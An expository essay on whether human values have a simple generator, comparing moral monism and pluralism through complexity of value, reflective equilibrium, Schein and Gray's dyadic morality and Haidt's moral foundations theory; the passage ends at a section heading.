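# Moral monism and pluralism in psychology, and whether human values have a simple generator

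## What would it mean for human values to have a simple generator?

Moral monists hold that one basic concern underlies morality, while pluralists hold that there are several, which do not reduce to one another. In psychology, the dispute is about how people actually make moral judgments. A leading monist theory traces these judgments to *perceived harm*, meaning harm as the person judging sees it. Its main pluralist rival traces them to separate concerns such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

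A second dispute, conducted mostly outside psychology, is about human values in general. Some writers suspect that something small in the mind produces all of the many values people hold. A person's *value generator* is whatever produces their particular values and moral judgments. A *compact core* is a value generator that someone could state briefly and that would still account for most moral judgments. Showing that perceived harm lies behind all moral judgment would not by itself establish that human values have a compact core, and showing that five separate concerns lie behind it would not by itself rule one out.

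### Why values might be complex

*Complexity of value* is the thesis that human values can't be compressed into one or a few simple rules. LessWrong's *Complexity of value*, a wiki entry from an online forum where much of this debate took place, frames the thesis in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given thing. A million zeros have low Kolmogorov complexity, because a one-line program prints them. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity, because most strings can barely be compressed. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one in 2ᵏ of all n-bit strings can be compressed by more than k bits. For example, fewer than one in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. But this argument applies to strings picked at random, and human values weren't picked at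 random, so the thesis needs some further reason to think that values resemble the coin flips more than the zeros.

Part of the reason is that people seem to want many different things. The LessWrong entry borrows a list from the philosopher William Frankena of things that many cultures value for their own sake: life, consciousness, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, a just distribution of goods, freedom, adventure, and a good reputation, among others. These don't look like means to any one end. A single drive can explain many actions, as the desire to survive does, but people want more than survival.

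The rest of the reason is evolutionary, and comes from *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on artificial intelligence who founded LessWrong. Natural selection has a single criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism leaves behind, counting the copies in its relatives. Yudkowsky asks why people don't simply want that. An agent that did would eat because food helps it reproduce, and would give up sweets as soon as they reduced its fitness. Such an agent is possible in principle, but humans have had the concept of natural selection for less than two centuries, and no early animal could work out that a fatty meal now would help it survive the winter and have offspring next summer.

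Evolution instead produced rewards for immediate events that tended to go with reproduction, such as tasting sugar and fat, having sex, forming strong alliances, helping siblings and finding things out. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get those rewards. People still pursue the rewards as ends in themselves, which is why they eat chocolate and use birth control. Yudkowsky describes this as a single goal splintering into "a thousand shards of desire". Each desire has its own history, so there is no particular reason to expect one formula to recover them all.

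The thesis matters for AI because designers can write a goal into a system by hand only if it is short enough to write, and if values are complex, every short goal omits something people care about. According to the LessWrong entry, losing even one component, such as the taste for novelty, could produce a future that most people would find unacceptable. If values had a compact core, designers might hope to find and state it.

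### Dai's question

Wei Dai (2011), in *What's wrong with simplicity of value*, accepted the evolutionary account of people's drives but questioned what it implies about their values. Dai proposed that if a person's real values are the ones they would endorse in *reflective equilibrium*, most of the apparent complexity could be "mere behavior" that they would discard after enough thought. A commenter, borrowing an example from Yudkowsky, asked whether Dai would discard the value of boredom in this way. Dai found that plausible, because although Dai felt boredom and acted on it, Dai saw no clear reason to turn it into a preference about how the future should go. Nobody counts the involuntary cursing of some people with Tourette's syndrome among their values, and how easily a person gets hooked on gambling is not a value either. So at least some of the detail in a person's brain is irrelevant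 to what they value, though it is unclear how much.

The term reflective equilibrium comes from the philosopher John Rawls, and Knight explains the method in *Reflective Equilibrium*. A person starts from considered judgments, which are moral judgments made when reasonably well informed, calm and without a personal stake. They then look for general principles that explain those judgments. When a principle and a judgment clash, they revise one or the other, and they keep revising until they reach equilibrium, where the principles and judgments fit together.

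In the narrow version of the method, the principles have to match the person's initial judgments, with only minor adjustments. In the wide version, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. They may give up any judgment, however firmly they first held it, and may end up with a quite different moral outlook. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete the wide version, so it serves as an ideal. Both versions draw on the looser notion of *idealized reflection*, which is what a person would come to endorse with more knowledge, more time and better reasoning.

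Dai's question has much more force on the wide version. Narrow equilibrium keeps nearly all of the starting judgments, so if those are messy, the principles that fit them will probably be messy too. Only the wide version lets a person discard many of those judgments. Even then, the outcome depends on how much the person wants tidy principles. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares ethics to fitting a curve through one's intuitions, where different ethicists make different trade-offs between the curve's simplicity and its accuracy. Someone with a strong taste for simplicity may well end up with a simple theory, but the simplicity could come mostly from that taste, in which case the theory is poor evidence that a simple core was there all along.

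Dai argued only that the evolutionary argument does not establish its conclusion, which seems right. The history of a drive explains why someone has it, but doesn't settle whether that person, thinking clearly, would want to keep it. Dai did not claim that values are simple. In the discussion under the post, others replied that the love of family or of varied experience would survive reflection, and Dai agreed that a person's equilibrium might be neither well defined nor unique.

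### Monism and pluralism in two senses

The words "monism" and "pluralism" can also refer either to what minds do or to what people would endorse. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) uses them in the first sense, for views about how many "irreducible basic elements" a psychological theory needs to explain the moral domain. Descriptive monists say one, and descriptive pluralists say more than one. Graham and colleagues are pluralists. They grant that a single construct is elegant but think that theorists often sacrifice completeness for elegance. They also stress that their project is descriptive and does not judge what is morally right.

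Philosophers more often use the same words for views about what actually matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) defines monism as the view that there is only one ultimate value, and pluralism as the view that there are several, which don't reduce to each other or to a "supervalue". A utilitarian who thinks only pleasure is good in itself is a normative monist. W. D. Ross, who held that there are several basic duties with nothing in common, was a normative pluralist.

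Either descriptive view is compatible with either normative one. A utilitarian can accept that people condemn acts out of five separate concerns, and think that four of them lead people astray. A normative pluralist might think that people react only to perceived harm and so overlook other things of value, such as knowledge.

Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded the modern psychology of moral development, did not clearly separate the two senses. According to Graham and colleagues, he thought that children who get enough practice taking other people's perspectives come to see authority and loyalty as justified only to the extent that they promote justice. This is an early, testable form of the idea that good thinking reduces morality to a core. Kohlberg later conceded to his critic Carol Gilligan that an ethic of care does not derive from justice.

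The Stanford entry also warns that "well-being" may be shorthand for several values, such as pleasure, health and achievement, in which case a theory on which well-being is the only value is monist in name only. One can raise the same worry about harm in psychology. *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2017) defines harm in terms of an intentional agent who causes damage to another mind. If "damage" is broad enough to include damage to souls, nations and forests, a critic can fairly ask whether the theory has one basic concern or several under one label.

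### Three claims that come apart

With those distinctions in hand, "human values have a simple generator" turns out to be at least three claims:

1. A single mental mechanism produces all judgments of moral wrongness.
2. That mechanism, together with everything it needs in order to yield actual judgments, is short to describe.
3. People who reflected under ideal conditions would recover that core and let the rest go.

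A hypothetical case shows how easily one of these can hold without the others. Suppose that all moral judgment came from one rule, "follow your group's norms". This would be a single mechanism, and through it the same child would grow up to condemn eating pork in one place and eating beef in another. Yet nobody could say what the rule condemns without listing the norms, their exceptions and their order of priority when they conflict. The *description length* of a theory is the number of bits needed to state the theory, its settings and its exceptions. Here the rule is four words long, but its settings, the group's norms, might fill many books. The rule also doesn't determine whether a person who learned that their horror at pork was mere conformity would keep it or drop it on reflection.

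A psychologist's theory can reasonably point to a group's norms without listing them, because the psychologist can go and observe them. But complexity of value is a thesis about how much information human values contain, wherever people store it, so the information in those norms still counts even if the theory leaves it out.

Real people are probably not such all-purpose learners. Graham and colleagues describe an experiment by Susan Mineka and Michael Cook in which young rhesus monkeys with no fear of snakes watched a video of an adult monkey reacting with fear to a plastic snake. They became afraid of it after one viewing. Monkeys that watched an adult react the same way to plastic flowers did not become afraid of the flowers. Graham and colleagues expect moral learning to be similarly uneven, with revenge much easier to teach than love of one's enemies. If they are right, even the group-norms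 theory must also specify which norms people learn readily, which makes it even longer.

It is just as easy to assume that a theory with several mechanisms must be complex. Five mechanisms that each took a paragraph to specify in full would make a shorter theory than one mechanism that took a thousand pages. So neither pluralism nor monism in psychology, if true, would settle whether the complexity of value thesis is correct.

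Different findings bear on each claim. On whether there is one mechanism, *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains* clarifies what monists and pluralists dispute. Both can accept that people use different mental processes for theft, assault and adultery. They disagree about whether the verdict "that's wrong" then comes from one moral analyzer or from several. Experiments can test this by checking whether the same features of an act affect the verdict in the same way whatever the offence. If a lack of intent excused an assault far more than it excused incest, that would be some evidence for separate systems, and *Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains* is part of this line of work. Evidence that people condemn acts they sincerely believe to be harmless would count against the specific claim that harm is the single basis of moral judgment. Neither kind of result would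 settle how long a description of human values has to be.

Description length depends on how much a theorist has to add before the mechanism gives the right answers. Gray and Pratt (2024), in *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, hold that people everywhere build perceptions of harm from the same elements, including intention, causation and suffering, but that these perceptions also depend on cultural context, so the theorist has to add information about that context. In twelve studies, Womick, Kubin and colleagues, in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, traced political disagreement to different assumptions about who is especially vulnerable to harm, and grouped the possible victims into four clusters: the environment, the "othered", the powerful and the divine. If four ratings per person, one for each cluster, were enough to predict what that person would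 condemn in new cases, the theorist would have little to add. But if every new case, such as a fetus, a flag or a river, needed its own entry, explaining morality by perceived harm would be much like saying "follow your group's norms".

These psychologists study moral judgment, but much of Frankena's list, such as beauty and adventure, has little to do with wrongdoing. The LessWrong entry allows that the morally relevant values might form a manageable subset of the whole. A short theory of moral judgment would support that possibility without shortening the rest of the list.

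Evidence on reflection has to come from observing whether people change their minds. One can test whether they give up judgments about purity or loyalty when they have more time, more information or better arguments, and whether different people end up with the same judgments. Convergence may be the harder part. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models a community whose members each reach their own equilibrium, and finds it surprisingly difficult to get the whole community to converge on a small number of equilibria. This result comes from a model rather than a study of people, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone would recover the same values as one careful thinker.

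Reflection could also lead someone to a simple moral theory that was not the source of their values. A person whose judgments come from five separate sources might still reason their way to utilitarianism, and Dai's suspicion would then be correct for that person even though descriptive monism was false. Conversely, people whose values did have a simple generator might not adopt it as their goal if psychologists showed it to them. *Thou Art Godshatter* contains something close to an example. Inclusive genetic fitness is a simple criterion that shaped every human desire, but it did so from outside the mind, so it is not itself a value generator. Most people who learn about it do not adopt it as their goal.

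## How does dyadic morality get many moral judgments from one template?

Perceived harm, unlike genetic fitness, would be a generator inside the mind. The psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray set out the full theory of dyadic morality online in 2017 and in print in 2018. They hold that people condemn an act to the extent that it seems to harm someone, and they apply this to flag burning and blasphemy as well as assault. "Dyadic" refers to the pair of someone who does harm and someone who suffers it.

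Schein and Gray open with a made-up verb. A man intentionally "gishes" a little girl, and she cries. More than 80% of people call acts like this one immoral, even though nobody knows what gishing is. They know only that the man meant to do it and that a child suffered. Schein and Gray infer that people carry a mental pattern combining intent and suffering, the *dyadic template*, and compare acts with it.

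### Three ingredients of condemnation

Schein and Gray argue that condemnation needs a broken norm and negative feeling as well as perceived harm, just as a fire needs heat, oxygen and fuel. Giving a stranger a million dollars breaks a norm, in the sense that nobody expects it, but it doesn't upset anyone, so nobody condemns it. Spitting into your own soup before eating it breaks a norm and disgusts people, but most of them don't see it as immoral in the way that theft is. Schein and Gray attribute this to the lack of a victim.

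They treat values in the same way. Many people value punctuality without thinking that lateness is immoral. Arriving late for a job interview is foolish, but a parent who sends in a child's college application too late has done something closer to a moral wrong, because the delay harms the child. Norms and feelings can strengthen condemnation, but harm turns an ordinary lapse into a moral one. Harm also often brings the other two ingredients with it. Murder, for example, breaks a norm and horrifies people largely because of what it does to the victim.

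Earlier monists proposed other cores for morality. Kohlberg chose justice, while Elliot Turiel, another developmental psychologist, chose harm, rights and welfare. Turiel argued that even children use these concerns to tell moral rules from conventions, such as what to wear to school. A school can change its dress code, but it can't make hitting all right by permitting it. Schein and Gray keep Turiel's emphasis on victims, but they disagree with Kohlberg's view that mature moral judgment comes from reasoning. They think people see harm intuitively, about as fast as they see that something is wrong, and that reasoning can only strengthen or weaken that perception.

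### What the template contains

In dyadic morality, harm means an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable victim, which is narrower than its ordinary meaning. An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, gives the example of car accidents, which hurt people but are not immoral, because immorality requires an agent with a mind capable of intention.

Agents and victims need different kinds of mind. In *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) describe a large survey in which people rated the minds of adults, babies, animals, God and other entities. The ratings fell along two independent dimensions: *agency*, the capacity to plan and act, and *experience*, the capacity to feel things such as pain and fear. Adults scored high on both, God and Google only on agency, and children and animals only on experience. The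 more agency people saw in something, the more responsible they held it, and the more experience they saw, the more they thought it deserved rights. People can therefore easily see a corporation as a villain and a puppy as a victim, but hardly the reverse.

Harm comes in degrees because each part of the template does. A chief executive who slaps a two-year-old clearly fits every part. A one-year-old who squashes an ant fits almost none, since people see little agency in toddlers and little capacity for experience in ants. Causation also varies, so people think it is worse to recommend a salad containing peanuts to an allergic rival than to keep quiet while the rival orders it.

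These are all perceptions, and people can differ about them. Schein and Gray mention two turkey farmers whom the writer Jonathan Safran Foer interviewed. One kept birds in tiny cages and saw them only in economic terms, while the other saw them as animals with a rich mental life.

The best evidence that the template affects moral judgment comes from the gishing experiments by Hester, Payne and Gray. Reading under time pressure, people condemned John more when he "gished Mary" than when he "gished", more when he did it intentionally than by accident, and more when Mary cried than when she laughed. "Gish" is a made-up verb with no meaning, so the condemnation must have come from the structure around it. This is good evidence that the template can produce condemnation, but it doesn't show that only the template can, because the sentences gave readers nothing else to condemn.

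Schein and Gray also asked 100 people online for the first morally wrong act that came to mind, and more than 90% named something that fits the template, such as murder, theft or abuse. In a timed task, people took about 600 milliseconds to classify murder and rape as harmful, and about 850 for disrespect and gossip. The more harmful the act, the faster they also classified it as immoral, even when the researchers controlled for how negative it was in general. Harmful acts therefore seem to be more typical examples of immorality, much as people consider a robin a better example of a bird than an ostrich. A pluralist can accept this, though, because people may judge the less typical acts immoral for reasons other than harm.

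### From harm to wrongness and back

Schein and Gray call the matching process *dyadic comparison*, in which the more harmful an act seems, the more immoral it seems. They also propose the reverse process, *dyadic completion*, in which people who already think an act is immoral fill in whatever part of the template is missing.

People may fill in a missing causal link. In one experiment, they blamed a driver more for running a stop sign when he was rushing home to hide cocaine rather than an anniversary present. They may also fill in a missing agent, as when they blame God for a natural disaster. The most important case for the theory is a missing victim. If someone breaks a norm without obviously hurting anyone, people should still start to see a victim. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* describes one sign of this, which is that people who had read about someone rubbing feces on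 a Bible rated a child as expressing more suffering.

Comparison and completion together make a *dyadic loop*. Smoking long seemed a matter of personal choice, until people learned that secondhand smoke harmed children. On this theory, the harm made smoking look wrong, which made it look more harmful, and so on. Schein and Gray think perceptions of harm and wrongness adjust to each other more or less at once, rather than in a slow series of steps. They expect the loop to turn small disagreements between groups into large ones. They also expect acts to enter the moral sphere more easily than they leave it, because someone who loses an argument about one harm will tend to find another.

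The loop makes the theory harder to test. If harm causes condemnation and condemnation causes people to see harm, a correlation between them does not show which came first. Jonathan Haidt, a leading pluralist, has argued that people often condemn first and cite harm afterwards to justify themselves, which would also produce a correlation. Experiments that change one and measure the other are much stronger evidence, which is the main reason to take the gishing results seriously.

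Schein and Gray also allow that people can learn that an act is wrong just by being told so, as parents often tell children. They think such rules last only if people come to associate the acts with harm. Some evidence for the strength of that association comes from seven-year-olds who were told that an arbitrary act, such as people covering their heads with sticks, was harmful, and who still judged it immoral three months later. But if direct teaching can start a moral judgment and harm only sustains it, then harm does not produce every moral judgment, which significantly weakens the case for a single mechanism behind them all.

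### How loyalty and purity become harm

Schein and Gray accept that people care about loyalty, purity and authority, but they deny that each has its own mechanism. They offer two ways the template could account for these concerns.

In a *transformation* of harm, the template stays the same while its contents change. The agent might be a neighbour, a corporation or a god, and the victim a child, the social order or a soul. The Brahmans whom the anthropologist Richard Shweder studied in India consider it a grave wrong for an eldest son to eat chicken after his father's funeral. They believe that the son has to clear his father's "death pollution" by keeping to a vegetarian diet, so eating chicken condemns the father's soul to suffer. Given that belief, what an outsider would see as just a meal fits the template, with the son as agent and his father's soul as victim.

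An *intermediary* of harm is a value that people treat as vulnerable in its own right, and they expect damage to it to harm someone. For example, one of Shweder's informants said that a widow who eats "hot" food will "lose her sanctity" and suffer as a result. Loyalty could work similarly if people think that betrayal weakens loyalty and that a group without loyalty can't protect its members. Schein and Gray said that nobody had tested this indirect route when they proposed it.

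Schein and Gray illustrate the template's flexibility by supposing there were 5 kinds of agent, 20 kinds of damaging act and 15 kinds of victim. A theorist would need to list only these 40 items to get 5 × 20 × 15 = 1,500 varieties of moral judgment. They note that the combinations are not fully independent, since some acts suit some victims better than others, as defiling suits souls. The template also does not specify which of the 15 victims a given culture recognises.

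Intermediaries raise a more basic worry, that the theory can't be false. Every wrong act goes against some value, so if going against a value counts as damaging a victim, every wrong act is harmful by definition. To avoid this, Schein and Gray need people to perceive actual suffering that results from the damage, as the widow's critic did, which makes the untested step rather important.

### One flag, two observers

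Suppose a man burns his country's flag alone at home, and Ruth and Daniel later read about it. They agree that he did it deliberately and broke a norm. Ruth is angry, and Daniel is slightly uncomfortable.

They differ mainly over the victim. Ruth thinks of her country as something that can be wounded, and she thinks of the soldiers who died for it. She thinks the man has done faint damage by weakening the respect that holds the country together. The act partly matches the template, so she condemns it, though less than she would condemn an assault. Through completion, having judged the act wrong, she then pictures its victims more vividly, perhaps a soldier's widow, or children growing up in a country that nobody will defend, and the act comes to seem worse. Daniel sees a man burning a piece of cloth. He can't find a victim, so the loop never starts, and he concludes only that the man has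 poor taste.

Schein and Gray's theory predicts what would change Daniel's and Ruth's minds. If Daniel learned that the flag had covered a neighbour's coffin, and that her family wanted it back, he should start to condemn the burning. If someone convinced Ruth that a secret act can't weaken a country, her condemnation should soften, although she might complete the dyad with another victim, such as the man's own character. A pluralist, who thinks Ruth is reacting to the disloyalty itself, would expect that argument to affect her much less.

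Schein and Gray asked people to compare disloyal acts, such as burning a flag in private, with unfair ones, such as signing a secret pledge to hire only people of one's own race. Conservatives saw the disloyal acts as more wrong and more harmful. This fits the story about Ruth and Daniel, but it would also happen if Ruth condemned the burning first and found the harm afterwards. Womick and colleagues' ratings of vulnerability are somewhat better suited to testing which comes first, because they concern possible victims in general rather than a particular act.

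### From the essence of morality to one ingredient of it

In 2012, Gray and colleagues proposed a stronger version of the theory, in which the mind reduces wrongdoing to intention and suffering. Perceiving minds was therefore the "essence" of moral judgment, and people understood *all* moral transgressions in terms of an agent and a suffering victim.

Much of their evidence came from people who perceive minds differently. Those with more autistic traits attributed less agency to adults, and adults with a diagnosis of Asperger's syndrome assigned unusually heavy blame for accidents. Those with more psychopathic traits attributed less experience to adults, children and animals. When researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right temporoparietal junction, a brain region involved in thinking about other minds, people paid less attention to intentions and more to outcomes. Perceiving minds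 therefore seems to matter for moral judgment. Calling it the "essence" of morality is a much stronger claim, because a judgment can depend on an ability without that ability being its essence.

Schein and Gray concede that at this stage the theory's claims had "outpaced the evidence", as many commentators had pointed out. Their version is more modest. It includes norms and negative feeling alongside harm. It no longer treats perceiving suffering as sufficient, because a person also has to care about it. Psychopaths, for example, can recognise that others feel pain, though less well than most people, without being moved by it. The new version also describes a statistical tendency that may have exceptions, though Schein and Gray expect these to be rare, unstable and hard to maintain.

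They also say their claims about other cultures are the least tested part of the theory. In one study, Chinese participants rated it more immoral to refuse an elderly person a seat on the bus than to murder that person. Schein and Gray suspect the question measured something closer to politeness, which seems plausible. But they add that norms also matter to morality and vary across cultures. Because the theory now includes norms and feelings, it can account for results that would have been a serious problem for it in 2012.

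Dyadic morality's remaining monist claim is that harm distinguishes immoral acts from other norm violations. Schein and Gray say their theory would be refuted if, with norms and feelings held constant, intuitive perceptions of harm had no causal link to intuitive judgments of immorality. But pluralists also expect such a link, since they count harm among the basic moral concerns. The theory could pass this test and still be wrong about purity, if people condemn impure acts in which they see no harm.

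### The theory since 2018

Gray, MacCormack and colleagues (2022), in *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment*, try to clarify the role of feeling by dividing it into gut arousal and people's evaluations of the act itself, such as how disgusting it is. They also treat perceived harm as an intuition, so a judgment based on harm need not come from cool calculation.

Gray and Pratt focus on how culture enters moral judgment and consider two answers. On a modular view, different moral concerns come from different mechanisms. They favour a constructionist view, on which different concerns are mixtures of the same ingredients, as pancakes and croissants are. They apply this view to purity and to the values in several other classifications. They also think telling stories about harm can help political opponents understand each other. *Intelligence and Moral Development*, a historical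 review, quotes a stronger claim from Gray, that "every fight about morality comes down to one thing: competing perceptions of harm". This goes further than the 2018 theory supports, since two people could agree about the harm and still fight over the norms.

One of the largest recent tests concerns health. In *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm*, Pratt, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2025) ran five studies and a pilot with 2,055 people in the United States to find out when people "moralize" health, that is, treat it as a matter of right and wrong rather than preference. They first built a questionnaire that separates the harm poor health does to oneself, to other individuals and to society.

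The researchers predicted that harm to other individuals, to oneself and to society would each be associated with moralizing health. In a sample of 700, only harm to other individuals was. Its standardized coefficient was .50, which means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on it moralized health by half a standard deviation more, with the other factors held constant. The coefficients were .00 for harm to oneself, .05 for harm to society and .01 for a general sensitivity to disgust. Another 196 people answered questions about eight specific issues. Harm to others predicted moralization of seven of the issues, including exercise, smoking and weight gain, with coefficients from .21 to .55. The exception was access to health insurance, where harm to oneself was the only predictor.

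The questionnaire may have biased these results. Its items on harm to oneself are mostly factual, such as whether being unhealthy makes pain more likely. The items on harm to others include "Unhealthy people tend to act harmfully toward other people in general", which is close to an accusation. People who agree with that may well moralize health for some other reason.

The experiments avoid this problem. Pratt and colleagues had 196 people read about Jordan, who goes to a crowded festival while ill. The illness was either extremely contagious or not contagious at all, and Jordan either looked normal or had oozing boils. Contagiousness accounted for about a third of the variation in how far people saw Jordan's behaviour as a moral issue (η² = .34), while the boils had no detectable effect (η² = .002). This is strong evidence that harm matters more than disgust in such cases. But pluralists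 already agree that infecting people is wrong because it harms them, and the boils are a disgusting symptom rather than an impure act.

In the last experiment, 282 people read about Jordan starting or stopping a sleep medication, and then read that doing so either causes or prevents traffic deaths. Their moralization of sleep aids rose from 1.49 to 1.70 on a five-point scale. The increase was small, and there was no control group whose second passage left out harm, so some of it could have come from answering the same questions twice. It is more informative that people thought worse of Jordan's choice when it caused deaths and better of it when it prevented them.

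Harm to society predicted very little, which is the most awkward result for the theory. Pratt and colleagues suggest that harm to individuals fits the template better because the victims are easier to identify. That makes sense for smoking, but Schein and Gray explain the condemnation of disloyalty partly by harm to groups and nations, whose victims are just as hard to identify. The three kinds of harm were correlated, so the result shows only that harm to society added little once harm to individuals was included in the analysis. Health may also be unusual. Still, if diffuse harm does so little to moralize health, anyone who uses it to explain Ruth's anger about the flag needs to say why it does so much more there.

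## How does moral foundations theory divide moral judgment, and why?

Moral foundations theory can explain Ruth's anger about the flag burning without identifying a victim. It holds that people's readiness to condemn disloyalty is separate from their readiness to condemn cruelty. Each *moral foundation* is an evolved readiness to treat one class of social concerns as moral, and culture then elaborates this readiness. The original theory listed five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

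### From three ethics to five foundations

Richard Shweder, who recorded the Brahmans' objection to eating chicken after a father's funeral, thought that Kohlberg and Turiel had studied only the part of morality that secular Western societies develop most fully. He concluded from his research in Bhubaneswar, India, that people around the world talk about right and wrong in one or more of three languages. The *ethic of autonomy* uses ideas such as harm, rights and justice to protect individuals. The *ethic of community* uses duty, respect and loyalty to preserve institutions and the social order. The *ethic of divinity* uses purity, sanctity and sin to protect what is divine in each person from degradation.

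Another anthropologist, Alan Fiske, proposed that people make moral judgments with the same four models they use for relationships in general: sharing within a group, deferring to rank, keeping things even, and trading in proportion. Jonathan Haidt had worked with both Fiske and Shweder and wanted to combine their schemes. According to Graham and colleagues, this proved impossible because Shweder had sorted what people say about morality, while Fiske had sorted relationships.

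Haidt and Craig Joseph, who studied how ideas of virtue vary between cultures, therefore started again in 2004. They looked for concerns that appear in moral codes around the world and that biologists could already explain. They compared morality to taste, since cuisines vary enormously although the tongue has only five kinds of taste receptor, and they settled on five "moral taste receptors". Critics have often called the list arbitrary because Haidt and Joseph chose it from their reading of five books and articles.

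Haidt and Joseph also made a stronger claim than Shweder did. They proposed that the foundations are parts of the mind, while Shweder's three ethics are ways of talking, which people might use for concerns that all come from one source.

### Four commitments

Graham and colleagues summarise the theory in four claims, and say that disproving any one of them would mean abandoning the theory.

The first is *nativism*, the view that some moral knowledge is innate. Moral foundations theorists use "innate" to mean "organized in advance of experience", so innate knowledge can still change considerably. They compare the mind to a book: genes write the first draft, and experience revises it. Nobody can work out the first draft from a single adult or culture, but ideas that recur in most of the world's finished books suggest a common starting point.

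The second is *cultural learning*. Graham and colleagues imagine a girl in a traditional Hindu household who often has to bow to elders, guests and gods. As an adult, she bows automatically when she meets a respected politician. A girl in a secular American home starts with the same readiness to learn about rank but has few chances to use it. She may grow up suspicious of authority, though she might still find it hard to call some elderly people by their first names.

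The third is that intuitions come first. A moral judgment usually comes as a sudden feeling, and people reason afterwards, mostly to defend it to others. Schein and Gray largely agree with this.

The fourth is pluralism, on which the two theories disagree. Graham and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect natural selection to have made the mind simple. Ancestral humans faced several recurring social problems, and people with a specialised response to each would have done better than people who worked out every answer from scratch. For the same reason, they say, animals have no general-purpose digestive organ.

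This argument makes pluralism plausible but doesn't establish it, because one mechanism can solve many problems. Graham and colleagues point out that every society has found ways to carry water, presumably through general intelligence, and they allow that societies might have invented fairness and food taboos the same way. They therefore need separate evidence that people are innately prepared to develop each foundation.

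### What each foundation is for

Graham and colleagues distinguish each foundation's *original triggers*, the things it evolved to detect, from its *current triggers*, the things that set it off today. The care foundation evolved to make parents respond to a suffering child, but baby seals and cartoon characters also set it off because they have childlike proportions. The table gives their account of all five foundations, with the evidence they had in 2013 that each is innate. They called the last foundation "sanctity".

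| Foundation | Ancestral problem | Original triggers | Current triggers | Early signs in infants or other primates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting children | A child's distress or need | Baby seals, cartoon characters | Both |
| Fairness | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Cheating, cooperation | Marital fidelity, broken vending machines | Infants; disputed in primates |
| Loyalty | Forming cohesive coalitions | Threats to the group | Sports teams, nations | Both |
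| Authority | Getting on within hierarchies | Signs of rank | Bosses, respected professionals | Primates only |
| Purity | Avoiding infectious disease | Waste products, diseased people | Immigration, "deviant sexuality" | Neither |

Current triggers let the theory explain a wide range of modern moral reactions. For example, a vending machine that keeps a customer's dollar behaves enough like a cheat to make the customer angry. But the concept also leaves the theory loosely constrained, because a theorist can nearly always find some resemblance between a modern offence and an ancient one after the fact.

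If purity evolved as a defence against disease, people in places with a history of more disease should care more about purity. *Moral Pluralism*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, cites a study that found this, and reports that historical disease levels also predicted concern for loyalty and authority, but not for care or fairness. Graham and colleagues suggest that the threat of infection makes groups more cohesive and stricter about their norms. If they are right, one ancestral problem helps to explain three foundations, so problems and foundations do not pair up as neatly as they do in the table.

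### Admitting a new foundation

In 2007 the theorists offered $1,000 to anyone who could demonstrate another foundation, show that two of the five should be merged, or show that one should be dropped. Nobody won the full prize, but three entries earned $500 each. The psychologist John Jost proposed liberty, Elizabeth Shulman and Andrew Mastronarde proposed a concern about waste when a group is pursuing a common goal, and the anthropologist Polly Wiessner proposed ownership.

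Haidt suggested liberty as a sixth foundation in 2012, but it has remained a candidate. The case for it is that people get angry at bullies and anyone else who dominates others, even when nobody has cheated. The authority foundation doesn't explain this anger, since it makes people respect rank. Researchers studying libertarians also asked whether their concern for liberty reduces to self-interest or to the existing foundations.

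Graham and colleagues later set out five criteria for a foundation:

1. People often condemn violations that don't affect them, for example in gossip.
2. Violations provoke a rapid emotional reaction.
3. The concern is widespread, though some cultures may suppress it.
4. There is evidence of innate preparation, ideally from young children and other primates.
5. An evolutionary model explains what advantage the concern gave.

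A candidate that meets all five must also be distinct from the foundations already on the list.

Graham and colleagues kept purity on their list of foundations, although it did not clearly meet the fourth criterion they set for new entrants. They knew of no precursor of it in other primates and no research on it in infants. They pointed to "cooties", a game in which children pretend to catch contamination from each other. The game appears in several distant cultures without encouragement from adults, but children start playing it at about seven or eight, after years of learning from the people around them. Graham and colleagues suspect that purity is the most recently evolved foundation, which could explain its absence in other primates.

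The number of foundations on the list is partly a matter of choice. Graham and colleagues compare foundations to planets. Millions of objects orbit the sun, but astronomers call only a few of them planets. Graham and colleagues likewise want to identify the social sensitivities that matter most for understanding moral disagreement. They don't claim to know how many foundations there are, and say the total could be 5, 27, 74 or 122.

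### The first questionnaire

Most research on the theory relies on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The first version has 30 items in two parts. In one, people rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is wrong, such as whether some people were treated differently from others. In the other, they rate how much they agree with moral statements, such as that people shouldn't do disgusting things even if nobody is harmed.

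Researchers then use *factor analysis* to find groups of answers that rise and fall together across people. If people who agree with one loyalty item tend to agree with the others, whatever they think about care, the loyalty items form a factor. Graham and colleagues found in 2011 that five factors described the answers better than one or two. This gives pluralism some support, though a model can fit the data better than the alternatives and still fit poorly.

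The comparative fit index, a common measure of fit, has a maximum of 1, and researchers usually want at least .90. *Correction* (Zakharin and Bates, 2024) lists results from earlier studies. The five-factor model scored .824 in an American online sample of 26,014 people and .829 in a national sample of 3,994 New Zealanders. The best-fitting model had seven factors in one British sample (.910) and three in another study (.87).

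Results from other cultures conflict. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of questionnaires, reports that the five-factor model failed to converge in a study of 27 countries, meaning that the statistical procedure could not reach a solution. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reached the opposite conclusion using a short version of the questionnaire in 30 societies. It divided those societies into WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) and non-WEIRD. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues object to such a division because societies differ by degree.

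### Why fairness became two foundations

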